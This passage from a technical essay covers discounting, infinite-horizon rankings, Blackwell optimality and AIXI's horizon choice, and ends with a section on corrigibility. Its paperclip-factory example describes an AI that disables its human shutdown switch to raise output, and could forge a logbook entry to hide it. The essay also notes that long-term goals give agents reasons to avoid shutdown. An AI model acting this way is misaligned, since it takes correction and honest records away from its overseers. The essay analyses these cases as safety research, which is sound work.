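Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking does exist if we require neither continuity nor a utility function. He started with the rule that one stream is better than another if some finite rearrangement of it is better by strong Pareto. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a theorem by Edward Szpilrajn guarantees that the rule can be extended to a complete ranking. The theorem depends on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many selections without giving a rule for making them. The theorem doesn't determine how the completed ranking orders the pairs that Svensson's rule left unranked.

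Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proves that no better method would avoid this. He shows that any complete and transitive ranking with finite anonymity and weak Pareto yields a set with no well-defined size, or measure. One can't prove that such sets exist, and so can't prove that the ranking exists, from the usual axioms of set theory plus "dependent choice", a weaker form of the axiom of choice that is enough for almost all of formal economics. The full axiom of choice implies that such a ranking exists, but even with it, nobody can define one explicitly and prove that it has these properties. Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion for payoffs of 0 and 1, using a version of Pareto between weak and strong. He shows that the ranking yields a "non-Ramsey set", a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has infinite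 subsets both inside the collection and outside it.

One of Lauwers's constructions shows where the problem comes from. In it, some sets of days count as decisive, and one stream is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high on a decisive set of days. This ranking is complete only if one part of every two-way division of the days is decisive, such as either the odd days or the even days. The overlap of any two decisive sets must also be decisive. The axiom of choice guarantees that some choice of decisive sets meets these requirements, but no explicit rule gives one.

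When payoffs are random, a complete ranking with finite anonymity can strictly order almost all pairs. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to Zame's paper of the same title, proves this with a small change to Svensson's argument. Zame had claimed that any ranking with finite anonymity must leave almost all pairs without a strict preference, but his proof used a step that is valid only for measurable sets. The mistake doesn't affect his other theorems, and his claim still holds for measurable rankings, which include the explicit rules people use.

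### Averages, running totals and the distant tail

An agent that maximises its average reward calculates each stream's average up to each day and compares the limits of those averages. It prefers the even-day stream, which averages 0.5, to the fourth-day stream, which averages 0.25. But it ignores any finite loss. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) points out that no finite initial part of a stream affects the limit. Losing a million on the first day and then getting 1 every day is as good to this agent as getting 1 every day from the start. It may even ignore infinitely many losses if they are rare enough. If it loses 1 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it has lost only 20 after a million days, or 0.00002 per day.

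The average may also have no limit. Suppose a stream gives 1 for one day, 0 for two days, 1 for four days, 0 for eight days and so on. Its running average is 1/3 after every run of zeros but approaches 2/3 at the ends of the runs of ones.

Overtaking compares running totals instead of averages. One stream is better than another if the difference between their totals eventually stays above some positive number. An agent that uses this rule notices a loss on the first day, because every later total includes it. But consider these streams:

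- A pays 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …
- B pays 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

The daily differences are 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on, which add up to 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Neither stream stays ahead, so overtaking doesn't rank them. This is common. If two streams have random payoffs from the same distribution, the difference between their totals almost always crosses zero infinitely often. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no real-valued utility function preserves the rankings that overtaking does give.

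The limit-inferior rule depends only on the distant tail. It values a stream at the highest level that payoffs eventually stay above, or get arbitrarily close to from below. *A Not so Myopic Axiomatization of Discounting* (Drugeon and Ha-Huy, 2018) contrasts this rule with a discounted sum, which depends mainly on a finite number of dates. The limit-inferior rule gives both streams in the opening example a value of 0, because both keep returning to 0. It gives a steady payoff of 0.4 per day a value of 0.4, and so ranks it above both. This rule suits an agent that wants to avoid permanent poverty, but not one that wants as much as possible. Lauwers suggests applying rules of this kind first, and then using another rule to choose among the best streams.

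### Discount factors close to 1

A very patient agent can also use discounting without choosing a discount factor. Under a rule that Zame calls the "patient limit", one stream is better than another if its discounted sum is higher for every γ above some threshold below 1. This rule ranks stream A above stream B, because the difference between their discounted sums is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is positive for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.999, the difference is 0.0005.

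The table compares the four rules on pairs of streams.

| | 1 every day, or the same but 0 on day 1 | 1 on even days, or 1 on every fourth day | A or B | 1 on even days, or 0.4 every day | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Tie | Even days | Tie | Even days | Pareto, and completeness if averages don't settle |
| Overtaking | 1 every day | Even days | Unranked | Even days | Completeness |
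| Patient limit | 1 every day | Even days | A | Even days | Finite anonymity and completeness |
| Limit inferior | Tie | Tie | Tie | 0.4 every day | Pareto |

Average reward and the limit-inferior rule violate even weak Pareto. A stream with rewards of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is better than nothing on every day, but both rules give it a value of 0. The patient limit and a discounted sum with a fixed γ both violate finite anonymity, because a positive reward on day 1 has a higher discounted sum than the same reward on day 2 for every γ below 1. Svensson's ranking is not continuous and has no utility function or explicit description.

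A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is at least as good as every other policy for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. Every finite MDP has such a policy. The value of any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios can cross only finitely many times unless they are identical, and a finite MDP has finitely many of these policies. The range of possible discount factors therefore divides into finitely many segments, and a single policy is optimal throughout each, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains. The policy for the segment closest to 1 is Blackwell-optimal.

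To see how this differs from maximising average reward, write a policy's discounted value as

g/(1 − γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1,

where g is the average reward, or gain, and h is a constant called the bias. Getting 1 every day is worth exactly 1/(1 − γ), and starting one day late is worth 1/(1 − γ) − 1. The gain is the same, but the bias is lower by 1. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes a hierarchy in which a gain-optimal policy maximises g, a bias-optimal policy also maximises h among the gain-optimal ones, and a Blackwell-optimal policy continues through all the remaining terms. Streams A and B have the same gain and the same bias, so only the vanishing terms separate them.

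The discount factor must be closer to 1 in some problems than in others. In the choice between 1 now and 2 after ten steps, the threshold is 0.933. If the delay is n steps, the threshold is 2^(−1/n), which is about 0.993 for 100 steps and 0.9993 for 1,000. If the later reward is only 0.1% larger than the immediate one and takes 1,000 steps to arrive, the threshold is about 0.999999. So no single discount factor is high enough for every MDP.

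*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the "Blackwell discount factor" as the level above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell-optimal, and proves that every finite MDP has one. This is stricter than requiring one particular Blackwell-optimal policy to stay optimal above that level, because a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal might tie with it at some higher discount factor, and an algorithm might return that policy instead. A designer who knows the Blackwell discount factor can find a policy that is both Blackwell-optimal and average-optimal by solving an ordinary discounted problem with a higher discount factor. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends the idea to two-player games, using interest rates, which fall as the discount factor rises. An interest rate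 is low enough for the game if it is below the threshold of every one-player problem created by fixing one player's policy.

Dewanto and Gallagher warn that setting γ too close to 1 can backfire because computers round numbers. At γ = 0.99999999, a reward of 1 every day is worth 100,000,000, and the same rewards starting a day late are worth 99,999,999. A program that stores about seven significant digits rounds both values to the same number, so it may choose the late start. Dewanto and Gallagher recommend a γ at least as high as the Blackwell discount factor but below a ceiling that depends on the precision of the calculation.

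The guarantee also fails if there are infinitely many policies, as an example from Lauwers shows. Successive generations can conserve a forest and get 0.25 each forever. Alternatively, they can let the forest grow for n generations, which get 0.1 each, and cut it down over the next n, which get 1 each. Everyone after that gets 0. If we scale the discount weights to sum to 1, conservation is worth 0.25 and felling is worth 0.1 + 0.9γⁿ − γ²ⁿ. The value of felling peaks at 0.3025, when γⁿ = 0.45. An agent with γ = 0.99 gets almost exactly this with n = 79, so the forest is gone after 158 generations. With γ = 0.999, it chooses n = 798, and the forest lasts for 1,596 generations.

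Raising γ only delays the felling, although for any particular felling plan, a high enough γ makes conservation better. All four patient rules rank conservation above every felling plan.

### No best time to stop

Patient rules have a different problem in the stopping problem from earlier, in which stopping at step t gives a single payoff of (t + 1)/(t + 2). Whichever step an undiscounted agent plans to stop at, it would do better by waiting one more step, but if it never stops, it gets nothing. It can get a payoff as close to 1 as it likes, but it has no best policy.

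The four rules fail in different ways:

- Overtaking ranks each stopping time above all earlier ones and ranks never stopping last, so it has no best option.
- Average reward and the limit-inferior rule give every policy a value of 0, because one payoff makes no difference to either. Never stopping is as good as anything else.
- No policy is Blackwell-optimal. Each γ has a best stopping time, but it gets later without limit as γ approaches 1.

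Hutter gives a similar example to show that the limit of good policies can be a very bad policy. An agent that knows it will live for m steps should stop at the last step and get nearly 1. As m grows, the best stopping time gets later, and in the limit the agent never stops.

A designer could instead tell the agent to accept any policy within 0.01 of the highest achievable value. The agent could then stop at step 98 and get 0.99. This seems sensible, but somebody has to choose the tolerance, just as they would a discount factor γ. A tolerance at least limits the loss directly, whereas the loss from a low γ depends on how long the task takes.

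### When discounted and average value agree

Hutter proves that an agent's average reward and its discounted value approach the same limit if both have limits. The average reward covers steps 1 to m, and its limit is the value it approaches as m grows. The discounted value at step k is the weighted average of all rewards from that step on, with the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1, and its limit is the value it approaches as k grows. The result holds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 and any discount weights that depend on the date, never increase and have a finite sum.

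Either limit can exist without the other. Hutter determines when one guarantees the other using the quasi-horizon, which is the total remaining weight at step k divided by the weight on step k. For geometric discounting it is always 1/(1 − γ), but for some other discount functions it grows with k.

- If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to k, a limit for the average value guarantees one for the discounted value.
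- If it grows at most in proportion to k, a limit for the discounted value guarantees one for the average value.

Geometric discounting satisfies only the latter condition. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, their average tends to 0.5. But an agent with γ = 0.9 assigns the future a value of 0.526 before each 1 and 0.474 before each 0, so its discounted value never converges. The swings are larger if rewards come in runs that get one step longer each time. The average still tends to 0.5, but the discounted value gets close to 1 at the start of each long run of ones and close to 0 at the start of each long run of zeros, because the agent puts nearly all its weight on a fixed number of upcoming rewards.

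The requirement that weights never increase is also necessary. If the agent gives no weight to odd steps and all the rewards come on odd steps, its discounted value is always 0 while the average reward is 0.5.

Hutter's theorem compares two ways of valuing the same sequence of rewards, so it doesn't imply that agents who use them will choose the same sequence. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 can have 1 now and nothing afterwards, or 0.4 at every step forever. The endless stream has a discounted sum of 0.8, so the agent takes the 1. From then on, its discounted value and its long-run average are both 0, as the theorem requires. An agent that maximised average reward would have chosen the stream and averaged 0.4 per step.

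### Is it wrong to prefer the present?

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that the time at which someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness, so a utilitarian must care about later generations as much as about the living. The mathematician Frank Ramsey agreed, and in 1928 he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weakness of the imagination. But Lauwers notes that Ramsey still used a discount rate in some calculations, because without one many plans can have the same infinite total.

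Koopmans preferred on ethical grounds to treat generations equally, but he gave this up because it conflicted with his other axioms. In his Nobel lecture, he called the effect of discounting on distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin," because it only denies them a permanently higher level of consumption that would require much lower consumption today.

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that perfect patience would require too much sacrifice from the present generation. If a sacrifice by one generation produces a benefit that lasts forever, the total benefit is infinite, so that generation should give up nearly everything it has. The problem gets worse if every generation can either consume its income or invest all of it and raise all later incomes by 0.01. Under the overtaking rule, each generation should invest if its successors will consume, but if they all reason this way,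 no generation ever consumes anything.

Lauwers replies that Koopmans and Arrow assume later generations will be at least as well off as earlier ones. If growth gives way to decline, as in the forest example, discounting could seriously harm people who are already worse off. Small differences in the rate also have large effects over long periods. Lauwers cites a calculation in which an investment of 1 must return about 16 after 200 years to be worthwhile at a discount rate of 1.4%, but about 206 at 2.7%.

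Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, looks for a compromise by requiring that neither the present nor the future alone determine every choice. Her solution adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on a stream's long-run behaviour. Drugeon and Ha-Huy let the weight on the distant future vary from one stream to another.

Chichilnisky's rule can make plans unstable if the agent applies it afresh each day. Suppose the discounted part has γ = 0.9, the two parts have equal weight, and exhausting a resource instead of conserving it raises the discounted part by 0.1 and lowers the long-run part by 0.095. The agent then prefers to exhaust the resource. One day in advance, the same choice raises the discounted part by only 0.09 but still lowers the long-run part by 0.095, so the agent plans to conserve the resource tomorrow and changes its mind when tomorrow comes. This is the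 same problem as in the last section, with discount factors of 0.9 and 1.

An agent with no time preference can also avoid having to compare endless futures if it faces a fixed risk of ending at every step, which has the same effect as geometric discounting. Sidgwick's principle allows this, because the agent gives less weight to later rewards only in proportion to the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy them. This works only if the risk stays high enough. If the chance of ending is 1% at the first step and halves at every step after that, the agent has about a 98% chance of going on forever, and the totals become infinite again.

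## AIXI and the choice of how far ahead to look

Most of the agents discussed so far know how their environment works. An agent that has to find out must still choose how far ahead to look, and this choice affects what it learns. AIXI is a mathematical definition of such an agent. Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

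AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. At the start, it gives each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long starts with 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 110 bits long. After every step, AIXI follows Bayes' rule and multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of what happened under that environment.

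Let ξ be the resulting mixture of environments and m the last step that counts. At step k, AIXI takes the action that attains the first maximum in

max over aₖ Σ over eₖ … max over aₘ Σ over eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(eₖ … eₘ, given the history and the actions),

where each e is an observation together with its reward r. The sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima assume that the agent will act as well as possible later. This is the same backward calculation as in the corridor example, but with complete histories in place of states.

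Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity K of every input. Leike proves that no program can even produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's actions, although for any chosen margin, a program can do this for an agent whose value is within that margin of AIXI's. AIXI is therefore an idealisation for studying very capable agents.

The formula does not specify the horizon m, so someone has to choose it, even if everyone agrees on a programming language for measuring simplicity. The choice of language also matters, because it changes the length of the shortest program and so the simplicity weights. Leike shows that an unlucky choice of weights can make AIXI behave very badly. Hutter was therefore too optimistic when he called the horizon "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model. He thought that the simplicity weights settled everything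 else.

The choice of horizon doesn't always matter. If the environment is a series of chess games that don't affect each other, every horizon at least as long as the longest game leads to the same moves. But a universal agent can't assume its environment divides into episodes like this.

### Four discount functions and their horizons

The table shows four of Hutter's options. The effective horizon is again the number of steps needed to cover 99% of the remaining weight. The examples use m = 1,000,000, γ = 0.99 and α = 2.

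| | Weight on step k | Effective horizon at step k | At step 100 | At step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | 0.99 × (m − k + 1) | 989,902 | 980,101 |
| Geometric | γᵏ | log 0.01 / log γ | 459 | 459 |
| Power | k^(−α), with α > 1 | about (100^(1/(α−1)) − 1) × k | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| Universal | 2^(−K(k)) | grows faster than any computable function | – | – |

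A fixed lifetime is the right choice if the designer knows when the run will end, but people often decide how long to run a system by looking at how well it performs. Geometric discounting removes the end date but introduces a time scale of 1/(1 − γ), which is just as arbitrary. For every such scale, some task needs a longer one. Hutter later gave the example that an effective horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

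Power discounting makes an agent more patient as it gets older. With α = 2, half of the remaining weight at step k falls within about the next k steps. Hutter finds this appealing because people aged k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. If the agent faces the opening section's choice between 1 unit now and 2 units in ten steps, it waits at step k when 2k²/(k + 10)² is greater than 1, so it takes the single unit up to step 24 and waits from step 25 on. Its plans are stable because it always counts from the same starting date, whereas a window covering the next k steps would move with the agent.

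Power weights also have no built-in time scale. If a designer divides each step into ten, the weights on any two dates keep the same ratio, whereas γ would need adjusting. The designer still has to choose α, however. With α = 3 the effective horizon is nine times the agent's age, and with α = 1.5 it is about 10,000 times its age. The starting date matters too, because restarting the clock would make an old agent impatient again.

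Hutter preferred the universal discount, which weights the reward at step k by 2^(-K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k. Some enormous numbers, such as 2^(2^16), have very short descriptions, so the agent keeps a noticeable share of its weight on extremely distant steps, however old it is. This gives the longest horizon that still guarantees a finite total discounted reward. A designer who wants a less patient agent can make later rewards smaller.

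The universal discount has two drawbacks. No program can calculate its weights exactly, so Leike's results, which assume a computable discount function, don't cover it. The weights also go up and down. Most steps near the millionth have a weight below one in a million, but the millionth itself usually has a shorter description and so a larger weight. An agent with these weights would prefer to receive a reward at a step whose number is easy to describe. Its plans would be stable, but it is hard to see why anyone would want this preference. The weights 1/(k ln² k) avoid both problems and still give a very long horizon. At step 1,000, it takes about another million steps to use up half of the remaining weight.

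### Working forever for a longer holiday

Hutter also considers an infinite lifetime. The agent has finitely many actions, so at least one must be the best next action for arbitrarily long lifetimes, and the agent could take that one. This rule always selects an action, but the result may be terrible.

Suppose an agent can take s² days of holiday after s consecutive days of work, and gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100, for a total reward of 100. Alternating between two days of work and four days of holiday would earn only about 73. The best time to stop working gets later as the lifetime gets longer, so with an infinite lifetime the agent works forever and gets no reward. Maximising average reward doesn't solve the general problem, because the average may not converge.

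Hutter wondered whether the choice of lifetime might hardly matter as long as it is very large and simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16) steps. In the holiday problem, however, an agent with this lifetime would work for about 2^32,768 days before its first day off. With a lifetime of 2^32 steps, which Hutter uses elsewhere as a realistic size, it would work for about 65,500 days and then rest for more than four billion. Over a run of 2^32 steps, an agent with the longer lifetime would be indistinguishable from one with an infinite lifetime.

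He conjectures that an infinite lifetime works in environments that are sufficiently "separable", a loose term for conditions that limit how much one part of a run depends on others. The holiday problem may violate these conditions because a day's work can be rewarded arbitrarily far in the future.

### Limiting the total reward instead

Shane Legg and Hutter removed the discount function when they defined a measure of machine intelligence. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* explains that discounting does two jobs: it keeps the total finite and it determines how much the timing of rewards matters. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the score of a policy π is

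Υ(π) = Σ over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where V is the expected total reward, without discounting.

This excludes many ordinary problems. A slot machine that pays 0.5 on every pull would exceed the limit on the third pull. To include it, its payments would have to shrink over time, and *Universal Intelligence* suggests geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to do this. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes Legg and Hutter's approach as delegating discounting to the environments. The sum includes environments with steep discounting and environments with hardly any, each weighted by its simplicity. The measure no longer needs a discount parameter, but the choice of programming language now also affects how much patience it rewards.

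Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the limit is an extra condition on environments. The limit seems natural for a game like chess, but a universe doesn't come with rewards for particular agents. They reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, so one can treat the limit as part of the agent's goal system.

A limit on total reward doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. The stopping problem satisfies such a limit, because its single payoff is always below 1, yet it has no best policy without discounting. This doesn't matter for a measure that only scores given agents, but a designer who wanted to build the highest-scoring agent would still face the problem that such an agent may not exist.

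### Missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI's mixture already contains something like a discount factor. The probabilities it assigns to all possible next observations can add up to less than the usual 1, because some programs stop producing output and no program can identify all of them in advance. Martin, Everitt and Hutter, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to adding a "death state" in which every reward is 0.

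If the missing probability were always 1 − γ, it would have exactly the same effect as geometric discounting, like the constant risk of ending described in the opening section. But AIXI's estimate of this probability changes with experience. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that AIXI becomes increasingly confident that its environment is safe, and that its estimated risk of death on the path it follows approaches zero, whatever the true risk is.

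As a simplified example, suppose an agent gives 99.9% probability to a world with a 1% risk of death per step and 0.1% to a world that looks the same but is safe. Each step it survives slightly raises its probability for the safe world. After 1,000 steps, that probability is about 96%, so the agent estimates its risk of death at about 0.04% per step. An agent in the dangerous world has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving that long, but if it does, it will still draw this conclusion.

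The implied discounting therefore fades, and the total expected reward may become infinite. The designer still has to choose a horizon. AIXI may also keep believing that actions it never takes would be fatal, because it gets no evidence about them.

The death state also makes the zero point of the reward scale matter. Leike notes that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the probabilities add up to 1, but can change it if some probability is missing. An agent that gets 0.5 per step loses by dying, but if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent gets −0.5 per step and does better in the death state.

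### A simulation with a reward six steps away

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested discount functions in AIXIjs, which runs small simulations in a web browser. They used AIμ, a version of AIXI that already knows its environment, so that learning wouldn't affect the results.

At each step, an agent could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move one step along a chain for no reward. The sixth consecutive move gave a reward of 1,000. The agents chose by sampling possible plans up to ten steps ahead, or seven steps under power discounting. Each run lasted 200 steps.

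| Discounting | What the agent did | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ ≤ 0.4 | Took the 4 every time | 792 |
| Geometric, γ ≥ 0.6 | Collected 1,000 every six steps | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | Planned to start along the chain at the next step, but always took the 4 | 792 |
| Power, α = 1.01 | Took the 4 for about 100 steps, then alternated, then collected 1,000 every six steps | 15,412 |

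With γ = 0.5, the agent switched erratically between the two rewards. Lamont and colleagues found no inconsistent actions with geometric or power discounting, as the theory predicts. They describe the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 as "eternally procrastinating" because it made the same plan at each of the 200 steps and never carried it out.

The hyperbolic formula can produce this behaviour, but not with the published value of κ. With κ = 1.8, starting along the chain at once makes the 1,000 worth 100, while taking the 4 first is worth only about 89 in total, so the agent should start at once. With κ = 10 and a ten-step search, the plans have these values:

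- Start along the chain now: 19.8
- Take the 4 once, then start: 20.5
- Take the 4 twice, then start: 18.5

This agent prefers to start at the next step, and when that step comes it will again prefer to wait one more. Lamont and colleagues also report that agents with κ below 1.8 were short-sighted and agents with κ above 1.8 were far-sighted. Their formula implies the reverse, since a higher κ means steeper discounting. The experiment illustrates procrastination well, but its values of κ are unreliable.

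The result for power discounting has a similar problem. Lamont and colleagues attribute the late switch to the agent's growing horizon. But with α = 1.01, the reward of 1,000 is worth about 164 at the first step, while taking the reward of 4 at every step of a seven-step search is worth about 10. An agent that planned exactly would go for the 1,000 from the beginning. The geometric agent with γ = 0.4 should also have gone for it, since the exact threshold is about 0.36. The sampling method or some detail of the program probably explains why the results differ from exact planning.

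### Exploration has to pay off within the horizon

An agent that doesn't know its environment sometimes has to give up reward to learn about it. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5, and a new machine either pays 1 on every pull, with probability 1%, or never pays. A single pull shows which. Trying the new machine lowers the expected reward by 0.49 at that step and raises it by 0.005 at every later step. Without discounting, the gains make up for the loss after 98 further steps.

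With geometric discounting, the later gains are worth 0.005γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 0.49 only if γ is above 0.9899. An agent with γ = 0.95 never tries the new machine. An agent with γ = 0.99 does, but wouldn't if the chance of success were 0.5%. Agents that don't try it make no mistake by their own standards, because most of the possible gains come too late to matter to them.

Suppose the agent weights step k by 1/(k(k + 1)), which is close to power discounting with α = 2. At the first step, half of its weight is on the present, so any reward it loses by experimenting then counts heavily. It plans from the beginning to try the new machine at about step 196, when the current step has only 0.5% of the remaining weight. If the chance of success were smaller, it would wait longer, but it would still try the machine eventually.

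According to Hutter, for every γ below 1, there are slot-machine problems in which an agent that plans perfectly, given its beliefs, can settle on the worse machine forever. With weights such as 1/k², the agent eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start, both in slot-machine problems and in MDPs where it can always get back to any state.

The last condition matters because real mistakes can be permanent. Leike points out that exploration may lead an agent into a trap. A longer horizon gives the agent more reason to explore, but it also makes falling into a trap worse. No horizon guarantees that AIXI will explore enough. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that, for any margin smaller than 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, eventually gets within that margin of the best achievable value in every environment,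 where values lie between 0 and 1.

### A universal agent without a world model

Like Q-learning, Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, doesn't model its environment. For each available action, it predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability it explores by picking an action at random. It can only check a prediction after H steps, so it records the results every N steps, where N is at least H, and uses N predictors in rotation.

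Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable value and stays there. They say it is the first model-free agent with such a guarantee in general environments. The proof assumes that AIQI's set of possible predictors includes the correct one, which depends partly on AIQI's own behaviour. The table shows settings that meet the theorem's conditions for a margin of 0.1.

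| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps covered by each prediction (H) | 66 | 917 |
| Steps between recorded results (N) | 104 | 1,307 |
| Possible values of a prediction | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Highest allowed rate of random actions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A more patient agent therefore has to wait longer for each result, distinguish more values and explore less often. Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI on three small games, but its predictions covered only 2 to 12 steps.

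The theorem also extends beyond geometric discounting, but only to discount functions whose weights eventually shrink by at least some fixed proportion at every step. This puts an upper limit on the effective horizon, so a single H can be long enough for the whole run. Power discounting doesn't meet this condition. With α = 2, the weight falls by about 2% between steps 100 and 101 but by only 0.02% between steps 10,000 and 10,001, so the effective horizon eventually exceeds any fixed H.

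AIQI doesn't need a growing horizon to discover the better slot machine. Even with γ = 0.95, it will eventually try the new machine at random, and once its predictions are accurate it will usually choose that machine if it pays 1. But its predictions still cover only H steps. If an action produces a reward only after 1,000 steps, an agent with H = 66 won't count that reward when it values the action, however often it tries the action.

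## An agent that cares how outcomes come about

Two agents with the same horizon can still want different things, because one may care only about the final result and the other also about what happens on the way. Suppose an AI system runs a paperclip factory for a year, and people can correct it or shut it down as long as a switch works. It is choosing between three plans:

- Leave the switch alone and make 100 tonnes of paperclips.
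- Disable the switch for ten months, so that nobody can interrupt production, and then repair it. This makes 140 tonnes.
- Disable the switch for good and make 150 tonnes.

An "end-state agent" values only the state of the world at the end of the year. It counts 1 for each tonne, and 60 if the switch works then. An "all-year agent" counts the same things but adds 10 for every month the switch works.

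| Plan | Tonnes | Months with a working switch | Value to the end-state agent | Value to the all-year agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 100 | 12 | 160 | 280 |
| Disable it for ten months | 140 | 2 | 200 | 220 |
| Disable it for good | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

The end-state agent takes control away from people and gives it back just in time. Valuing a working switch at the end more highly wouldn't change this, because the first two plans both end with one. The all-year agent leaves the switch alone, although it is just as far-sighted and wants paperclips just as much.

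The all-year agent's preferences are ordinary. If the state includes the month and whether the switch works, the agent's utility is an undiscounted sum of Markov rewards (γ = 1), so its plans are stable.

### A corrigible paperclip maximiser

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes calls a preference "consequentialist" if it judges a course of action by the state of the world after the action is over, especially long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes argued in 2021 that a very capable agent could have both kinds. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he explains that consequentialist preferences make an agent powerful, because the best way to accomplish ambitious things is to want them accomplished. They also make it dangerous, because almost any long-term goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down.

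Byrnes wanted to design a "corrigible" agent, meaning one that lets people shut it down or change its goals. Such an agent doesn't disable its off-switch, and repairs the switch if it breaks. It also doesn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to. He doubted that any utility function over future states could produce all this behaviour, and proposed a planner that works roughly as follows:

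1. It learns abstract concepts from books and videos, including "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control".
2. It considers many possible plans and judges how well each one fits each concept.
3. It combines the judgements into a single score and prefers plans with higher scores.
4. If a plan leads somewhere so strange that the concepts stop making sense, it subtracts points or asks a person.

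The concept about paperclips describes a future state, but the one about control describes the whole course of events. Byrnes thinks people use concepts of the second kind all the time. For example, "going to the football game" covers what someone does now, what happens at the game and what they expect to happen afterwards.

His main evidence that such an agent could be capable is that people have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines. This is good evidence that mixed preferences don't prevent long-term planning, but it doesn't show that they never reduce what an agent achieves. The all-year agent, for example, gives up 50 tonnes of paperclips to keep its switch working.

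The all-year agent repairs its switch. If the switch breaks after three months, repairing it is worth 90 tonnes for the remaining months and 60 at the end, so the agent would give up as much as 150 tonnes to repair it. Stuart Armstrong's earlier "indifference" method adjusts an agent's utility so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. According to Byrnes, an agent built this way apparently wouldn't repair the switch. Byrnes was wrong to suggest that earlier work had considered only future states, since, as a reader pointed out, the indifference papers already used utility functions over histories.

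A single combined score also means the agent will trade away control for enough extra paperclips. If disabling the switch for ten months raised output above 200 tonnes, the all-year agent would disable it. A two-number utility like those discussed earlier, with control ranked first, would prevent this, but output would then matter only as a tie-breaker.

### Are these still preferences over consequences?

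Byrnes first described his distinction as one between "preferences over future states" and "preferences over trajectories", where a trajectory is a complete history. A critic objected that a history consists of consequences too. On the critic's definition, an agent is consequentialist if it ranks its policies only by what would happen if it followed them, as the all-year agent does.

Byrnes replied that he had not meant "trajectories" to exclude anything. Even a rule such as "don't turn left now" ranks histories, with all those that include a left turn now tied for last and all the others tied for first. Because readers kept misunderstanding the term, he rewrote the post to contrast preferences over future states with "other kinds of preferences". The critic has a reasonable case about the word "consequentialist", but the choice of word doesn't affect how the two factory agents rank their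 plans.

Another reader argued that the distinction fails because states contain records. If an accurate logbook lists every month in which the switch worked, the end-state agent could have the all-year agent's preferences by caring about what the logbook says at the end of the year. Byrnes considered two extreme cases. If the agent can tamper with the logbook, it will disable the switch and write a false entry. If nobody can tamper with the logbook, the agent behaves as though it cared about the whole year, and the logbook is just how the designer gave it that preference.

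His more useful test is whether an agent looks like a typical goal-seeker. If an agent were pursuing a particular state of the world in ten years, an observer could guess that it would seek power, even without knowing which state it wanted. The guess would be much less reliable if the agent cared only about the next five seconds and then got a new set of preferences. An agent with a mixture of preferences may fall anywhere between these extremes.

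### What "in control" has to mean

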